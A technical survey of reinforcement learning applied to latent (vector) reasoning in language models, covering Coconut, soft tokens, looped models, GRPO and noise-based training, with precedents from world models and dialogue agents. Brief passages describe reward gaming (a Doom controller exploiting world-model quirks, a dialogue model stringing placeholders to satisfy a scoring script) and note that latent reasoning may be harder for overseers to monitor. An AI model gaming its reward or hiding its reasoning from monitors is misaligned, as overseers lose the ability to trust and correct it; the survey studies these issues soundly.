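# Reinforcement learning on latent reasoning states: task-success rewards, coherence rewards and training stability

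## What is a latent state, and how can it be rewarded?

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its attempts at a task and making the behaviour behind the high scores more likely. Developers of language models have mostly applied it to reasoning written out in words. But some models carry part of their reasoning in vectors (lists of numbers inside the network) that never become words, and since 2025 several research groups have tried to train those vectors in the same way. A latent state is a vector that carries intermediate reasoning. A latent step is one round in which the model produces a latent state and passes it back to itself, and a latent trajectory is the whole sequence of steps leading to one answer.

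Most of the experiments use small models, with eight billion or fewer parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Most also use mathematics problems, because a short program can check a numerical answer.

### From text to vectors and back

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one in a table that it learned during training. That vector is the token's embedding. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, write the rest of the process in two lines:

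$$H_t = \text{Transformer}(E_t), \qquad P(x_{t+1} \mid x_{\le t}) = \text{softmax}(W h_t)$$

Here $E_t$ is the list of embeddings for the $t$ tokens so far. The transformer is a stack of layers, and each layer updates the vector at every position using that vector and those at earlier positions. $H_t$ contains the last layer's output vectors, and the one at the current position, $h_t$, is the last hidden state. The matrix $W$ converts $h_t$ into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. The model draws a token from those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs again.

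One such run is called a forward pass, and in a standard model its depth is fixed, however hard the question. Linch (2026), in *What is neuralese and why is it bad?*, compares the output of a single pass to a snap answer. Chain-of-thought reasoning works around this limit by having the model write intermediate steps before it answers. Suppose the question is how many eggs remain when someone buys 3 boxes of 12 and breaks 5. The model writes "3 × 12 = 36", and later passes take the 36 as input and only have to subtract 5. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares the written text to the scratchpad a person uses to work through a hard problem.

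When a model reasons in a scratchpad, the output of its last layer must be reduced to a single token before it can enter the first layer again. In Huginn, a model described below, the hidden state holds 5,280 numbers, while one token from its vocabulary of 65,536 amounts to 16 bits. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), who built Huginn, call this wasteful in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*. Hao and colleagues add that most tokens in a written chain only keep the sentence fluent, yet the model spends nearly as much computation on them as on the few that need real planning.

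Although the scratchpad is wasteful, people can read it. Chivers (2026), in *OpenAI’s new Astra model has private thoughts*, described the frontier models of September 2026 as writing their ideas down in English, which makes them easier to interpret. Chivers was responding to a report in *The Information*, relayed by Hashim, that OpenAI had built its Astra model with a new architecture that could make the reasoning harder to monitor. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), quoting TechCrunch, calls the technique "recurrent depth", the term that Geiping and colleagues use for looping a model's layers.

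### Feeding the last hidden state back

The simplest way to skip the words is to use $h_t$ directly as the next input embedding, as Hao and colleagues do in Coconut (Chain of Continuous Thought). A marker token after the question switches the model into latent mode. In this mode, the model repeatedly runs a forward pass and appends the last hidden state, which serves as the latent state, to its input without applying $W$ or sampling a token. After a set number of rounds, a second marker switches the model back to ordinary text for the answer.

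In ordinary training, a model never receives its own hidden states as input, so Coconut needs a curriculum. Training starts on problems with fully written solutions, and at stage $k$, $k \times c$ latent states replace the first $k$ written steps, where $c$ is the number of latent states per step. For GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, Hao and colleagues set $c$ to 2, ran three stages and then removed any remaining written steps, so that the finished model answered after six latent states. At every stage they scored the model only on predicting the text that remained after the latent states. This trains the latent states to help predict that text, whether or not they summarise the steps they replaced. The learning signal reaches them by backpropagation, the standard method of tracing an error back through the calculation that produced it. This is slow here because six latent steps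 require seven sequential forward passes.

With GPT-2, a small model from 2019, Coconut answered 34.1% of GSM8K problems correctly. The same model scored 42.9% with written reasoning and 16.5% with no reasoning. Coconut used about a third as many tokens as written reasoning did (8.2 against 25.0). When Hao and colleagues dropped the curriculum and trained on the final stage from the start, accuracy was 14.4%, no better than with no reasoning.

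Other controls help separate the effect of the vectors from that of the curriculum. With the same curriculum but identical filler tokens in place of the latent states, the model scored 24.1% on GSM8K, so about ten points of Coconut's score there come from what the model feeds back to itself. There is much less evidence that the vectors help on ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles that require search. Coconut scored 97.0% there and written reasoning 77.5%, but filler tokens reached 96.6%, and the curriculum with nothing in place of the removed steps reached 95.5%.

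### Feeding back soft tokens

Larger models pose a problem for Coconut. In models above roughly seven billion parameters the input table and the output matrix are usually separate, so a last hidden state is not in the format that the first layer expects. Zhang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Thinking*, argue that even extensive retraining struggles to bridge the gap. They go through the vocabulary instead. Say the model gives "add" a probability of 0.6, "multiply" 0.3 and "divide" 0.1. An ordinary model would draw one of the three. Soft Thinking feeds back the average of their embeddings in those proportions:

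$$0.6\,e(\text{add}) + 0.3\,e(\text{multiply}) + 0.1\,e(\text{divide})$$

This average, called a soft token, is the latent state in this family of methods. Only the most probable tokens enter the mixture. Because the result always lies among the model's existing token embeddings, the method works on an existing model with no training. On QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, Zhang and colleagues raised average accuracy over three mathematics benchmarks and one science benchmark from 83.84% to 86.32%. The gain is smaller, 1.64 points, when compared with written reasoning in which the model always takes the most probable token. The model was not trained on mixtures, and long runs of them can lead to repetition, so the method stops the reasoning early once the model has been confident for several steps in a row.

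Soft tokens are attractive because they might let a model follow several lines of reasoning at once. However, *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners* (2025) probed several models and found that they relied predominantly on the most probable token in the mixture, which would make a soft token behave much like the ordinary word it replaced.

### Looping the layers

Coconut and soft tokens extend the reasoning one position at a time along the sequence. A looped model instead adds depth by running the same layers several times before it emits each token.

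Huginn has three parts. Two layers at the start (the prelude) turn the text into vectors $e$, a core block of four layers runs repeatedly, and two layers at the end (the coda) produce the next-token probabilities. The state $s_0$ starts as random noise, and each loop computes

$$s_i = R(e, s_{i-1})$$

where $R$ is the core block. The latent state is $s_i$, which contains one vector for each position in the text. The text vectors $e$ enter afresh on every loop, which keeps the process stable. With 32 loops the model has an effective depth of 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers, though it stores only eight. Geiping and colleagues trained this 3.5-billion-parameter model on 800 billion tokens and varied the number of loops at random, so that a user can choose how many to run.

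*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Ouro, a pair of models with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters that loop their whole stack of layers up to four times. The latent state is the hidden state after each loop. Unlike Huginn, Ouro is trained to predict the next token from the hidden state after every loop, using its output matrix, a difference that matters for reinforcement learning. After each loop, an exit gate also estimates the probability that the model should stop there. Pretraining weights the error of each loop's prediction by that probability, so the model learns to produce intermediate states that yield usable predictions. After 7.7 trillion tokens of training, the two models matched standard ones of 4 and 8 billion parameters on most benchmarks.

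A looped model can still write a chain of thought, as the reasoning versions of Ouro do, while running several latent steps for each token. Those latent steps may not amount to step-by-step reasoning. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) examined Huginn's latent steps on arithmetic tasks and found little evidence of structured reasoning, although its methods could not rule it out. Huginn also scored significantly higher on GSM8K when it could write out its working. "Latent reasoning" is therefore best taken as the name of a design rather than a description of what the vectors contain.

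### Policy gradients and GRPO

Reinforcement learning starts from a rollout, which is one sampled attempt at a problem from prompt to final answer. A checker then gives the rollout a reward $R$, for instance 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The aim is to change the model's parameters $\theta$ so that the expected reward rises. The checker is an outside program, so there is no error to trace back through it. The policy gradient avoids the need to:

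$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[R] = \mathbb{E}\left[R \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o \mid q)\right]$$

$\pi_\theta(o \mid q)$ is the probability that the model produces output $o$ for question $q$. Training samples an output, finds the change in the parameters that would make that output more probable, and takes a step in that direction in proportion to the reward. For written text, the log-probability is a sum over the tokens, so every token in a rewarded rollout contributes to the update.

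Raw rewards make for a noisy signal, because a correct answer to an easy problem counts as much as one to a hard problem. The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline, meaning the reward one would have expected anyway. What is left is the advantage. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older and widely used algorithm, trains a second model of about the same size to estimate the baseline. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper method, group relative policy optimization or GRPO, which samples several rollouts for the same problem and uses their average. For rollout $i$ in a group with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$,

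$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If four rollouts earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. Training makes the first and last rollouts more probable and the middle two less so. If only one of the four had been right, its advantage would have been about +1.73 and each failure's about −0.58, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly. If all four had been right, or all wrong, every reward would equal the mean and the model would learn nothing from the group. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO often uses far more samples per prompt than related algorithms, because it scores each answer only relative to the others in its group. DeepSeekMath used 64 per question.

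GRPO also has two safeguards, clipping and a Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty. Clipping tracks the ratio between a token's probability under the updated model and its probability when the rollout was sampled, and stops rewarding further change once the ratio leaves a narrow band. With a band of 0.8 to 1.2, once the probability of a token in a successful rollout has risen by 20%, raising it further brings no extra reward. The KL penalty grows as the model's predictions drift away from those of a frozen reference copy, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. This penalty is optional, and *AURAL* (2026), which trains latent reasoning in a speech model with eight rollouts per prompt, uses no reference model.

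All of this requires each step to have a probability that training can raise or lower, but a plain Coconut step has none because it is a fixed calculation with no random choice.

### Where a reward can attach

The reward is most often attached to the final answer. If it depends only on whether the answer is correct, it is a task-success reward, and GRPO gives every step of the rollout the same advantage. Implementations add small extra rewards. *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* (Butt, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2025) gives 100 points for a correct answer, 10 for a wrong one in the required format and 0 otherwise. AURAL adds a bonus for using fewer of the 64 latent steps it allows, and scales the bonus by the quality of the outcome, so a bad answer reached in few steps gets no bonus. *Reinforcement Learning for Latent-Space Thinking in LLMs* (Özeren and Assenmacher, 2025) applies GRPO to a Coconut-style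 model by leaving the latent states out of the formula and adjusting only the probabilities of the text tokens. The latent states then change indirectly, because the answer depends on them.

A model can also be rewarded for its intermediate steps, which is called a process reward. This is straightforward in principle when the reasoning is written. DeepSeekMath, for example, trained a separate model to score each step. Latent reasoning must first be turned into something that can be scored. One option is a decoder, a separate model that translates latent states into readable text, which a program or another language model can then grade. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) gives a coherence reward, which is a modest bonus on top of a correct answer, to latent states whose decoded steps fit together. *Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome* (Williams and Tureci, 2026) describes a method called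 LSRL, which decodes Huginn's state after each loop and has GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, score the text. Williams and Tureci object that this is costly because it calls an outside model for the intermediate states of every rollout.

A latent vector can be scored directly, without translating it into text. In *Latent Thinking Optimization*, Du, Dong and Ning (2025) sampled five latent trajectories from Huginn for each training problem and labelled each by whether its answer was right. They then trained a classifier to predict the label from the vectors and used its output as the reward. Özeren and Assenmacher tried something similar with a single linear layer that maps each latent state to an estimated reward.

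Looped models like Ouro offer one more place to apply a reward, because they can produce a next-token prediction after each loop. Standard GRPO adjusts only the last loop's prediction. Williams and Tureci replace that prediction's log-probability with a weighted sum of the log-probabilities from all the loops. With four equally weighted loops, each loop's prediction has a weight of one quarter. The reward is still the correctness of the final answer, but their method changes credit assignment, which is how the reward is attributed to the steps in a rollout.

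Nobody has a set of correct latent states to compare with, and this difficulty underlies all of these choices. Anyone can check the line "3 × 12 = 36", but a vector of several thousand numbers has no reference answer, and two models could represent the same multiplication by entirely different vectors. Özeren and Assenmacher give this as the reason neither Coconut's curriculum nor GRPO supervises the latent steps directly. Du and colleagues go further and suggest that a latent state may not be correct or incorrect in itself, so they define a good trajectory as one that leads to a right answer.

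That definition is workable, but it counts a lucky guess as good reasoning and a sound trajectory with a slip in the last line as bad. Grading the decoded text instead assumes that the text reflects what the vector contributed to the answer, which may not be true. Spreading the answer's reward over every loop assumes that the early loops should already predict the tokens that turn out to be right.

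## What did earlier reinforcement learning in latent spaces show?

Researchers used rewards to train game players, robots and dialogue systems that work in learned vectors well before anyone tried this on a language model's reasoning. Nobody could supply correct vectors for these systems either, so most researchers tied the vectors to something the reward could not easily change, such as a camera image or a frozen network.

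### World models

An agent that learns from camera images needs a lot of practice, and practice in the real environment is slow. A world model is a network that predicts what the environment will do after each action, so the agent can practise on predictions instead. Predicting every pixel would take a lot of computation, so these models compress each image into a latent state and predict the next latent state.

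Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels*, built such a system, called PlaNet. Its training raises the average value of

$$\ln p(o_t \mid s_t) - \mathrm{KL}\big[\,q(s_t \mid o_{\le t}, a_{<t}) \,\|\, p(s_t \mid s_{t-1}, a_{t-1})\,\big]$$

where $o_t$ is the image at time $t$, $a$ stands for the actions and $s_t$ is the latent state. The first term is high when a decoder can rebuild the image from the latent state. The second term is the gap between the state the model infers once it has seen the image ($q$) and the state it predicted beforehand ($p$). A similar term trains the model to predict the reward. To act, PlaNet tries out 1,000 sequences of 12 actions inside the model, adds up the predicted rewards, narrows its search around the best 100 and repeats this ten times. It carries out the first action and then plans again. On a simulated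 running cheetah it scored 662 after 1,000 episodes. D4PG, a strong algorithm that learns without a world model, scored 524 after 100,000, though it did much better than PlaNet at spinning an object with a finger (985 against 700).

A planner that searches for high predicted reward will also find cases where the prediction is wrong. Hafner and colleagues point out that such errors are easiest to exploit when the model predicts a single fixed future. PlaNet's predictions have a random component, and the agent did not learn at all without it. They suggest the randomness may give the plans a safety margin.

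In *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained a world model on recordings of a scene from the video game *Doom* in which monsters throw fireballs. They then trained a controller entirely inside the model and moved it to the real game. The score is the number of time steps survived, up to 2,100. A temperature setting controls how random the model's predictions are.

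| Temperature | Score inside the world model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the lowest temperature, the controller looked nearly perfect in the model but did no better in the game than random play, which scored 210. In early runs, it had found ways of moving that stopped the model's monsters from firing or made fireballs vanish as they formed. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes this as optimising against the quirks of a neural network. The controller was a single linear layer, trained with an evolution strategy (a method that keeps and varies the best of many random candidates) instead of a policy gradient, so exploiting a learned model does not take a sophisticated policy. It did have the unusual advantage of being able to read the world model's hidden states, which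 Ha and Schmidhuber compare to seeing the game engine's internal memory.

PlaNet's successor, Dreamer, replaces the search with a trained policy. In *Dream to Control* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2019), the policy starts from states in the agent's past experience and acts for 15 predicted steps, while a second network estimates the reward after those steps. Every step is differentiable, so backpropagation can trace the predicted reward back through the latent states to the policy. The world model stays fixed during policy updates, so they cannot reshape the latent states to make the policy's actions look better. Dreamer's average score over 20 control tasks was 823 after five million steps, against 332 for PlaNet. D4PG reached 786 after 100 million steps.

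The same experiments also tested whether reward alone can make latent states useful. Hafner and colleagues trained versions of Dreamer whose world models learned from different signals. Reconstructing the image worked best on most tasks, and a contrastive objective, which trains the model to match each state to its own image among others, solved about half. Predicting only the reward was not enough. They argue that it should be enough in principle with large and varied data, but that rewards are often too sparse.

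MuZero supports that argument. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) describes how it turns the board or screen into a hidden state, then uses that state to predict the best moves, the likely outcome and the reward. Its training doesn't require the hidden state to rebuild the image, yet MuZero played Go, chess and shogi at a superhuman level. According to Hafner and colleagues, it needs a large amount of experience. A reward for correct answers, given once per rollout, is closer to the sparse case in which Dreamer failed without images.

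Another risk is that latent states trained to be predictable from one another can become trivial to predict because they contain almost no information. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes DreamerV3, which switches off the predictability terms in its training loss once they fall below about 1.44 bits, so that training concentrates on reconstructing the input and predicting the reward. Coherence rewards for reasoning could have the same weakness, since steps that contain very little information are easy to make consistent.

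Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) present Dreamer 4, the current system in this line, in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*. The model has two billion parameters and learned Minecraft from 2,541 hours of recorded play, without playing during training. It obtained an iron pickaxe in 29% of hour-long test games and a diamond in 0.7%. A vision-language model that they trained to imitate the same recordings obtained the pickaxe in 11%.

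Several design choices in Dreamer 4 limit how much the policy can exploit the model's errors. During reinforcement learning, the main network is frozen and only two small output networks change, one that chooses actions and one that estimates future reward. A KL penalty keeps the policy near a copy trained by imitation. The part of the network that predicts the next frame does not receive the agent's task as input. It was trained on an unselected sample of the recordings, because a sample full of successes would have made its predictions too optimistic. The model is still imperfect. When a person played inside it, 14 of 16 tasks were possible, and inventory items sometimes changed over time.

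### Choosing what to say before choosing the words

*Rethinking Action Spaces for Reinforcement Learning in End-to-end Dialog Agents* (Zhao, Xie and Eskenazi, 2019) uses the latent state to represent an action, rather than the environment as in a world model. An encoder reads the conversation and picks a latent action $z$, which roughly decides what the reply should do, and a decoder turns $z$ into words. In the best versions, $z$ consists of ten variables with 20 possible values each. Both parts first learn from human dialogues. Reinforcement learning then uses the policy gradient to adjust how the encoder chooses $z$, while the decoder stays fixed.

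Zhao and colleagues compared this with the usual method, which treats every word as an action and uses the reward to update the whole model. One test used MultiWoz, a set of 10,438 conversations about topics such as trains and restaurants. The reward was the success rate, the share of dialogues in which the system supplied everything the user had asked for. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the replies people wrote, and BLEU measures how much the model's wording overlaps with theirs.

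| Where the reward applied | Success rate | Perplexity | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words, before training | 60.96% | 3.98 | 18.9 |
| Words, after training | 79.07% | 17.11 | 1.4 |
| Latent actions, before training | 57.36% | 4.05 | 19.1 |
| Latent actions, after training | 79.2% | 5.22 | 12.8 |

The two methods ended with almost the same success rate, but the model trained with rewards on its words no longer produced English. It had learned to string together placeholders for train numbers, places and days, which met the scoring script's criteria. Mixing in one round of ordinary training on human text for every hundred rounds of reinforcement learning improved the language but limited the reward.

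The same thing happened in a negotiation game where two sides divide up books, hats and balls. The word-level model learned to keep insisting on the hat and the ball until the simulated partner gave in. The number of different replies it used across the test scenarios fell from 109 to 5. The latent-action model earned slightly less (7.27 against 7.61), but its number of different replies rose from 58 to 202.

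The fixed decoder kept the latent actions meaningful, because every $z$ still had to pass through a network trained on human dialogues. This protection was only partial, since BLEU fell by a third on MultiWoz, although some of that drop may come from replies that gave more information than the human ones.

A fixed decoder is also reliable only for latent vectors like those it saw in training. Zhao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on continuous latent actions, drawn from a Gaussian distribution, was unstable and often diverged. They suspect that exploration reached vectors the decoder had never seen in training, where its output is undefined. Latent reasoning may face the same problem because it mostly uses continuous vectors. Soft tokens stay among the model's existing word embeddings, but Coconut's design doesn't confine hidden states in this way.

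### Steering a frozen generator

In robotics, a current counterpart to the fixed decoder is the diffusion policy, a network trained on human demonstrations to control a robot. It starts from random noise $w$ and refines it step by step into a movement. Under common settings, $w$ is the only source of randomness, so the same camera view and the same noise always produce the same movement.

Wagenmaker, Nakamoto and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning*, leave the diffusion policy unchanged and train a small second policy to choose the noise vector $w$. The large policy is part of the small policy's environment. The small policy outputs a vector, the robot moves and a reward comes back. Training therefore doesn't require access to the large policy's weights or backpropagation through the denoising steps, which takes a lot of computation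 and is numerically unstable.

On a real robot arm, a policy trained on ten demonstrations put a cube in a bowl in 2 of 10 attempts. After about 40 episodes of steering, it succeeded in 9 of 10, while a standard reinforcement learning method given the same demonstrations never succeeded. Steering also improved π0, a general-purpose robot model with 3.3 billion parameters. After 80 episodes, its success at switching on a toaster rose from 5 in 20 attempts to 18 in 20.

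Because the weights are frozen, the generator still turns noise into the sorts of movement it learned from people, which keeps the latent space meaningful. Freezing them also limits how much steering can improve the policy. Wagenmaker and colleagues acknowledge that a policy trained on very narrow data may offer too few options to choose between, and that they cannot tell in advance how much a given policy can improve. In their simulated benchmarks, for example, steering raised the score on one puzzle from 0 to 37, but on a smaller version of the same puzzle the policy scored 0 with or without steering. An earlier method, Parrot (2020), used an invertible generator, in which every possible movement corresponds to some noise vector. Diffusion models don't guarantee this, though they have worked much better on real robots.

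Freezing the main language model is also one way to steady training on latent reasoning, at the risk of a similar limit.

### Learning a private code

The closest precedent for a model passing vectors to itself is agents passing messages to each other. In *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016) gave several agents a shared reward, different information and a channel that carried one bit at a time. The agents started with no language and had to develop a code, but sending a useful message brought no reward until the receiver had learned how to act on it.

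The obvious method, which treats each message as an action and learns by trial and error, can fail. Suppose the reward is +1 or −1 depending on a digit that only the sender sees, a digit that only the receiver sees and the receiver's action. Before the two share a code, +1 and −1 follow every message equally often, so every message has an average reward of zero and the sender learns nothing.

Foerster and colleagues' alternative, called DIAL, lets the sender transmit a real number $m$ during training. The channel adds random noise and squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1:

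$$\hat{m} = \text{logistic}(m + \varepsilon), \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

The receiver uses $\hat{m}$ to estimate the future reward of each action. When that estimate is wrong, backpropagation carries the error through the channel to the sender, showing how a slightly different message would have changed it. These corrections depend on what the receiver observed and did, so they do not cancel out as the rewards do. After training, the channel sends 1 if $m$ is above zero and 0 otherwise.

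In one game, two agents each saw a handwritten digit and had to guess the other's after exchanging four usable bits. Agents trained with DIAL reached the best possible performance when they shared one set of weights, while agents trained by trial and error did not learn the game at all. The noise was essential. In another game, a riddle about prisoners who can communicate only through a light switch, messages without noise clustered around the middle of the range, where rounding to 0 or 1 destroys the information in them. Noise pushed the messages towards the two ends.

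The messages got their meaning only from how the receiver learned to use them, not from an image, decoder or frozen network. The noisy, narrow channel only ensured that the code still worked after rounding. Foerster and colleagues could still work out the code because each message was a single bit, so they could tabulate which bit an agent sent for each digit.

Coconut has the same kind of connection, from a model to itself, and its training also backpropagates errors through the latent states.

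### How reasoning states differ

In most of this work, the reward came from an environment, and the latent vector represented part of that environment or an action to take in it. Each state that Dreamer infers from experience has a corresponding recorded image. Coconut's six latent states for a word problem have no such record, and a correct answer earns the same reward whatever those states contain.

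The earlier systems could also keep the part that learned from reward separate from the part that gave the vectors their meaning. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, notes that a language model is both the policy and the world model. Unless developers freeze some of it, an update that changes how the model produces a latent state also changes how it reads that state and how it writes the answer. The same was true of Foerster and colleagues' agents with shared weights, although their messages had one bit and a latent state has thousands of numbers.

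Ha and Schmidhuber could test their controller in the real game and see how little of its score it kept. Researchers who reward latent states through a decoder or classifier can similarly check whether answers improve as the reward rises. But accuracy measures only the answers, and there is no equivalent of the real game for testing the intermediate steps.

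## How can reinforcement learning adjust a reasoning step that is a vector?

GRPO learns from differences between rollouts of the same problem, but a Coconut-style model produces no differences while it reasons in vectors. If the model attempts the egg problem eight times, each attempt does the same calculation on the same text, so all eight pass through the same six latent states. If the model then always picks the most probable token, all eight answers are also the same, and every advantage is zero.

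In *Dropout-GRPO*, Jung (2026) ran this case as a control, using a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model already trained with Coconut's curriculum. The model scored 27.29% on GSM8K both before and after GRPO. Its scores on two other sets of arithmetic word problems did not change either.

Sampling the answer's tokens solves only part of the problem. The eight answers may differ, but they all follow from the same latent states, so their rewards cannot be used to tell whether different states would have been better. The latent states also still have no probability for the policy gradient to raise or lower.

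### Adding Gaussian noise

Butt and colleagues get around both difficulties by adding noise to soft tokens. At each latent step the model averages its word embeddings as usual, which gives a noiseless vector $h_t$. Training then adds a random amount to every number in it, drawn from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$\tilde{h}_t = h_t + \sigma\,\varepsilon_t, \qquad \varepsilon_t \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

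The model receives $\tilde{h}_t$ as its next input, so different rollouts now take different paths. Each step also has a probability density, from the standard formula for a Gaussian in $n$ dimensions:

$$\pi_\theta(\tilde{h}_t \mid \tilde{h}_{<t}) = (2\pi\sigma^2)^{-n/2}\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert \tilde{h}_t - h_t \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Taking the logarithm gives

$$\log \pi_\theta(\tilde{h}_t \mid \tilde{h}_{<t}) = -\frac{\lVert \tilde{h}_t - h_t \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2} + \text{constant}$$

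The constant depends only on $n$ and $\sigma$, which training doesn't change, so it drops out of the gradient. This leaves the squared distance between the vector the model used and the one it would have used without noise. Training adds up these terms over all the latent steps, adds the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens, and multiplies the total by the advantage.

A two-dimensional example shows what this does to the vector. Let the noiseless vector be (1.0, 2.0), $\sigma$ be 0.5 and the noise be (0.3, −0.4), so the model uses (1.3, 1.6). The squared distance between the two vectors is 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25, so the log-probability, leaving out the constant, is −0.25/0.5 = −0.5. If the rollout has an advantage of +1, the gradient for the noiseless vector is the noise divided by $\sigma^2$, which is (1.2, −1.6). A step of 0.1 times that gradient moves the noiseless vector to (1.12, 1.84),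 closer to the vector the model used, and the log-probability rises to −0.18. With an advantage of −1, the noiseless vector moves to (0.88, 2.16) and the log-probability falls to −0.98.

Backpropagation finds the parameter change that would move the vector in the right direction, since training cannot set the vector directly. One rollout is weak evidence that the noise helped, because an answer can be right in spite of it. Over many rollouts, helpful directions add up and the others tend to cancel. The successful step above also multiplies the density by about 1.38, which is already outside a typical clipping range, and such changes grow with the number of dimensions.

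The update treats the recorded noisy vectors as fixed inputs, so training doesn't have to trace errors back through the whole chain of latent steps. The computation needed for that kept Coconut's chains to about six steps, whereas Butt and colleagues trained with chains of up to 512.

They used Llama models with three and eight billion parameters and a Qwen model with three billion. They trained the models with RLOO, an algorithm closely related to GRPO that compares each rollout's reward with the average reward of the others in its group. They set the noise scale $\sigma$ to 0.33 times the root-mean-square norm of the token embeddings, a measure of their typical size, so the noise is somewhat smaller than the signal. They also tried "fuzzy" tokens, which consist almost entirely of the most probable token's embedding, with the same noise added.

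The scores below are for the three-billion-parameter Llama model, trained on MATH, a set of competition problems, and tested on 500 others from the same source (MATH-500). Pass@32 is the share of problems solved in at least one of 32 attempts, and pass@1 is the share solved in a single attempt. In greedy decoding, the model always takes the most probable token. All the models wrote their reasoning in words during this test.

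| Training | Pass@1, greedy | Pass@1, sampled | Pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0% | 25.2% | 82.0% |
| Written tokens | 49.1% | 47.8% | 78.7% |
| Fuzzy tokens | 48.5% | 37.3% | 81.5% |
| Soft tokens | 44.5% | 38.9% | 82.2% |

Butt and colleagues describe the three kinds of training as broadly comparable at greedy pass@1. Soft tokens did worse than written ones here, but slightly better when the same model was trained and tested on GSM8K (77.2% against 75.9%). At pass@32, soft and fuzzy training generally did better on the Llama models, but much of that advantage comes from preserving variety that the untrained model already had. In the table, soft-token training kept pass@32 at its original level, while written-token training lowered it by about three points.

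Models trained on soft tokens also did best when they reasoned in written words after training. On GSM8K, the Llama model trained on that dataset with soft tokens scored 77.2% with written reasoning and 74.5% with noiseless soft tokens, and the gap at pass@32 was similar (97.9% against 94.2%). Fuzzy tokens, which barely mix words, did about as well as soft ones. These results suggest that the benefit came from the noise during training rather than from the ability to reason in mixtures of words. They support the method more as a way to train a model that writes its reasoning than as a replacement for written reasoning.

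The amount of noise matters less than where it is added. On GSM8K, fuzzy training gave between 75.5% and 78.1% with noise scales from 0.1 to 1.0, but a scale of 3.0 gave 65.4%, below the untrained model. Accuracy also fell below the untrained model's when the noise was added to the last hidden state or to the scores for every word, instead of to the embeddings. *Beyond Imitation* has the model learn the variance of the noise instead of fixing it.

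### Adding noise to the word weights

In *SofT-GRPO*, Zheng, Gu and colleagues (2025) object that Gaussian noise makes it harder to tell which words deserve credit for a success. A vocabulary has far more words than an embedding has numbers, so many different mixtures of words add up to the same vector. Suppose the embedding of "six" lay exactly halfway between those of "five" and "seven". If a noisy vector at that point led to a success, that could be a reason to favour "six", or to favour "five" and "seven" equally. The noise can also produce a vector that no mixture of words would give.

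This objection concerns the method's precision but not its validity, because the Gaussian formula still gives a correct gradient for the noisy model. Backpropagation divides the credit among words according to how well each word's embedding lines up with the noise.

SofT-GRPO puts the noise on the word weights instead. For each word $i$ with probability $p_i$, it draws a random number $\epsilon_i$ from a Gumbel distribution, which is lopsided and occasionally gives large positive values. It adds this to the word's log-probability and turns the results back into weights:

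$$g_i = \log p_i + \epsilon_i, \qquad y_i = \frac{\exp(g_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(g_j/\tau)}$$

The soft token is the average of the embeddings with weights $y_i$, so it always stays among the existing embeddings. With Gumbel noise, word $i$ has the highest score with probability exactly $p_i$, so each word gets the largest weight in the mixture as often as ordinary sampling would choose it. A low temperature $\tau$ brings the mixture close to the embedding of the highest-scoring word.

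Take the earlier mixture of "add" (0.6), "multiply" (0.3) and "divide" (0.1), with noise of 0.2, 1.4 and −0.3 and a temperature of 0.5. The new weights are about 0.27, 0.73 and less than 0.01, so this rollout mostly follows "multiply". Because the noise has a known density, the step has a log-probability:

$$\log \pi_\theta(g) = \sum_i \left[-(g_i - \log p_i) - e^{-(g_i - \log p_i)}\right]$$

The derivative for each word's log-probability is $1 - e^{-\epsilon_i}$. In the example, this is +0.18 for "add", +0.75 for "multiply" and −0.35 for "divide". If the rollout succeeds, the update pushes most strongly towards "multiply", which the noise promoted, and pushes against "divide", which the noise demoted. This update gives every word in the mixture its own signal, whereas ordinary GRPO works from the one word it sampled. Later work on training collapse claims that Gumbel updates of this kind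 have a flaw.

Zheng and colleagues report that, on three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, SofT-GRPO beat GRPO applied to written tokens by an average of 0.13 points at pass@1 and 2.19 points at pass@32. The pass@1 result is effectively a tie, but still an improvement on Gaussian noise, which they criticise for severely reducing average accuracy. The sampled results in the table above fit that criticism better than the greedy results do.

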